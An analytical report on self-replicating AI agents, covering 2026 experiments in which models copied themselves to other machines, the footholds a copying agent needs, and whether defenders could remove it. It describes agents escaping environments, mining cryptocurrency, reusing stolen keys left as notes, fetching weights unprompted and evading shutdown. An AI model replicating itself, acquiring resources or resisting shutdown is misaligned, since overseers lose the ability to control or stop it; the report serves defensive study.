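Anthropic's test shows less about self-copying than the table might suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the controlling model, GLM-5.2, takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server. On the devices it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that could not have done the job itself. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on the test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical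 rate.

In these three experiments, people set the models or the worm to spread. Whether a model would try without being told seems to depend on the situation. Air and colleagues cite AISI's tests, in which no model tried to replicate unprompted, and a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines.

### The footholds of a self-copying agent

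*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the model's weights, the application code around it and the software environment it runs in. To persist, an agent would also need computing power, a way to pay for it or steal it, and some record of what has worked.

| Foothold | What a victim can remove | What a hosting company can remove | What takes a wider group |
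|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Those on its own machines | Those on servers it rents out, once it knows which | Copies spread over many owners and countries |
| Stored weights | Files on its own storage | Files in customers' storage, or a public download page | Stolen or public weights that others have already saved |
| Accounts | Accounts on its own systems, and its own stolen credentials | Customer accounts that the agent opened or took over | Accounts at email, telephone and payment companies |
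| Money | Payments from its own accounts | Prepaid credit for servers | Bank balances and cryptocurrency |
| Notes for later copies | Files on its own systems | Files in storage it provides | Copies on public websites and other people's machines |

A running copy is the only item on the list that acts by itself. For an open-weight model, finding every stored file is hopeless because thousands of people have the same file for ordinary reasons. It is also mostly unnecessary, since weights on a disk do nothing until something starts them. Defenders would do better to look for running copies, the scheduled tasks that restart them, and the instructions given to each new copy. In the four-machine chain, each copy passed on the original prompt.

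If the weights of a private model are stolen, each stored file is worth finding, because anyone else who finds it gains a model that was never on sale. The developer can help identify the files, but it can't delete them from somebody else's server.

Public download sites complicate eradication. In a minority of successful runs at Palisade, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, without the researchers suggesting it. Hugging Face could close that route by removing the model, but this would inconvenience every legitimate user of the model, and copies on other sites would remain.

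Money is the foothold least like those in the earlier cases. An agent that can pay for a server doesn't have to break into one, so there may be no victim to notice anything. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka kendi kendini kopyaladı* mentions a report that a system built by Alibaba researchers escaped its environment and tried to mine cryptocurrency. A bank can freeze an account if someone identifies it, but cryptocurrency that the agent holds itself, without an exchange, is much harder to take away.

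Notes left by agents may be the easiest thing to overlook. At OpenAI, one model left a stolen key and another used it six days later. Anthropic tested a milder version, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The AI That Refuses to Die*, in which successive copies of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each inherited notes on what the previous ones had tried. If a defender removes all the running copies but leaves such notes on a public site, the next agent that finds them will have much less work to do.

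Incomplete removal is also more costly when the thing being removed multiplies. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number over days. Suppose it doubles every three days and there are 1,000 copies. A cleanup that removes 999 of them has a 99.9% success rate, and after ten doublings, or 30 days, there are about 1,000 again. (This assumes that the devices remain open to the same attack, as Conficker's victims did if nobody had patched them.)

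### Compared with a worm or a human spy

Much of what works against ordinary intruders would still work against a self-copying agent, because the agent has to reach a machine over a network, get in through a flaw or a credential, and use the machine's resources. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that dividing up networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching all still interrupt the spread of the worm built by Guan and colleagues. The worm's creators did not try to make it stealthy, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long such a worm could stay hidden.

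An ordinary worm runs on almost anything, but an agent that copies itself along with a capable language model needs graphics processors (GPUs) with a lot of memory. Air and colleagues think the agent's main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such machines that are both reachable and easy to break into. Defenders can therefore start by checking GPU machines. Cloud companies know which of their customers rent GPUs and can see unusual use.

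Guan and colleagues' worm partly gets around this. It installs the model only on machines with a GPU, and copies on weaker devices send their queries to those machines. Removing a GPU machine may therefore disable many of the copies that depend on it, unless they can reach another one. But the worm installs the model on every GPU machine it takes over, so defenders would have to find them all.

Household devices are plentiful but slow. Anthropic's 15 Android television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a reply of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes. Smaller models run faster but make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) installed a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list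 and didn't exist.

The weights are also bulky. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests was about 119 GB, which takes around 16 minutes to send over a gigabit connection and more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared sending that much data to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". This objection is strong for an accounting firm's network but weaker for a company that trains AI models, where people move files of this size every day and the machines also have GPUs.

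Unlike a conventional worm, a self-copying AI agent can change tactics. WannaCry, a worm that hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, relied on flaws its makers had chosen in advance, and patching those flaws stopped it. Guan and colleagues' worm learns about new flaws from public security notices as it spreads, and it exploited three that were published after its model was trained. Patching one flaw therefore closes only one route, as OpenAI discovered with Artifactory. A company that takes a month to install patches would give such a worm a month to exploit each newly published flaw.

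Exact copies of an agent don't evolve. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an agent that copies its own weights file reproduces without variation, so natural selection has nothing to act on. The paper's experiments with offspring that are trained anew used tiny models of 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. For now, a copied agent would adapt by reasoning and taking notes. Every copy would share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool many others.

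There might be no one to arrest, and even if the police caught a person who had launched the first copy, the other copies wouldn't need further instructions. Conficker also kept running without its operators, though it could only do what they had programmed. An agent with an open-ended task has no obvious reason to stop, so the spread model's constant rate of attack is more realistic for an agent than for a spy.

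### Could anyone remove it once it had spread?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) presents the pessimistic case about agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a specific testing threshold for this threat and chose to measure general autonomy and adaptation instead. The two positions are compatible because an agent would need those general abilities before it could survive on its own.

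Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

A year after METR, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what could be done about an AI that had already spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Vermeer, who works at the research organisation RAND, looked at three extreme measures:

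- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse**, which would damage electronics over a wide area. It would also damage hospitals, power grids and the defenders' own equipment.
- **A global internet shutdown.** This would keep the copies from reaching new machines, but those already running could continue where they were. In the terms used for the earlier cases, it is containment.
- **Specialised AI tools** sent out against the rogue system. Their makers would have to trust them on the same networks, and they would have to find copies that people couldn't.

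Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which summarises the study, reports that none of the three measures is reliable and that all risk severe collateral damage. This is discouraging for the worst case. But Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle take alone and quickly, so the study doesn't cover a slower joint effort by cloud companies, banks and police, of the kind governments have used against botnets.

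The 2026 experiments revived the argument. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said the world was approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months.

Most security specialists were less alarmed. O'Reilly thought that in a real company, even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening, and compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Michał Woźniak, another independent expert, found Palisade's work interesting but no cause for serious concern, according to Večernji list's *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Anthropic's report had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration",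 as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility Anthropic raised after the summer's incidents, but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The sceptics are judging whether today's models could get started in a monitored network, and they have the better evidence on that question because no experiment has included active defenders. METR and Vermeer ask what would happen after a capable agent had become established, and the sceptics' arguments don't make that problem easier. The agents hardest to remove might not spread through monitored networks at all. A few copies on rented servers, paid for on time, would make none of the noise that O'Reilly describes.

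Early detection would matter a great deal, because a cleanup has the fewest copies to find in the first days. Air and colleagues put the time to make one copy at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. The limited number of suitable machines would slow the growth in copies well before the 10 days were up.

Defenders might spend days confused about what they are facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a mock National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack. The players learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind it, and identifying who was responsible was one of their main needs. Hugging Face took about as long to learn who was behind the attack on it in July 2026, and in that case the attackers had an owner who eventually got in touch.
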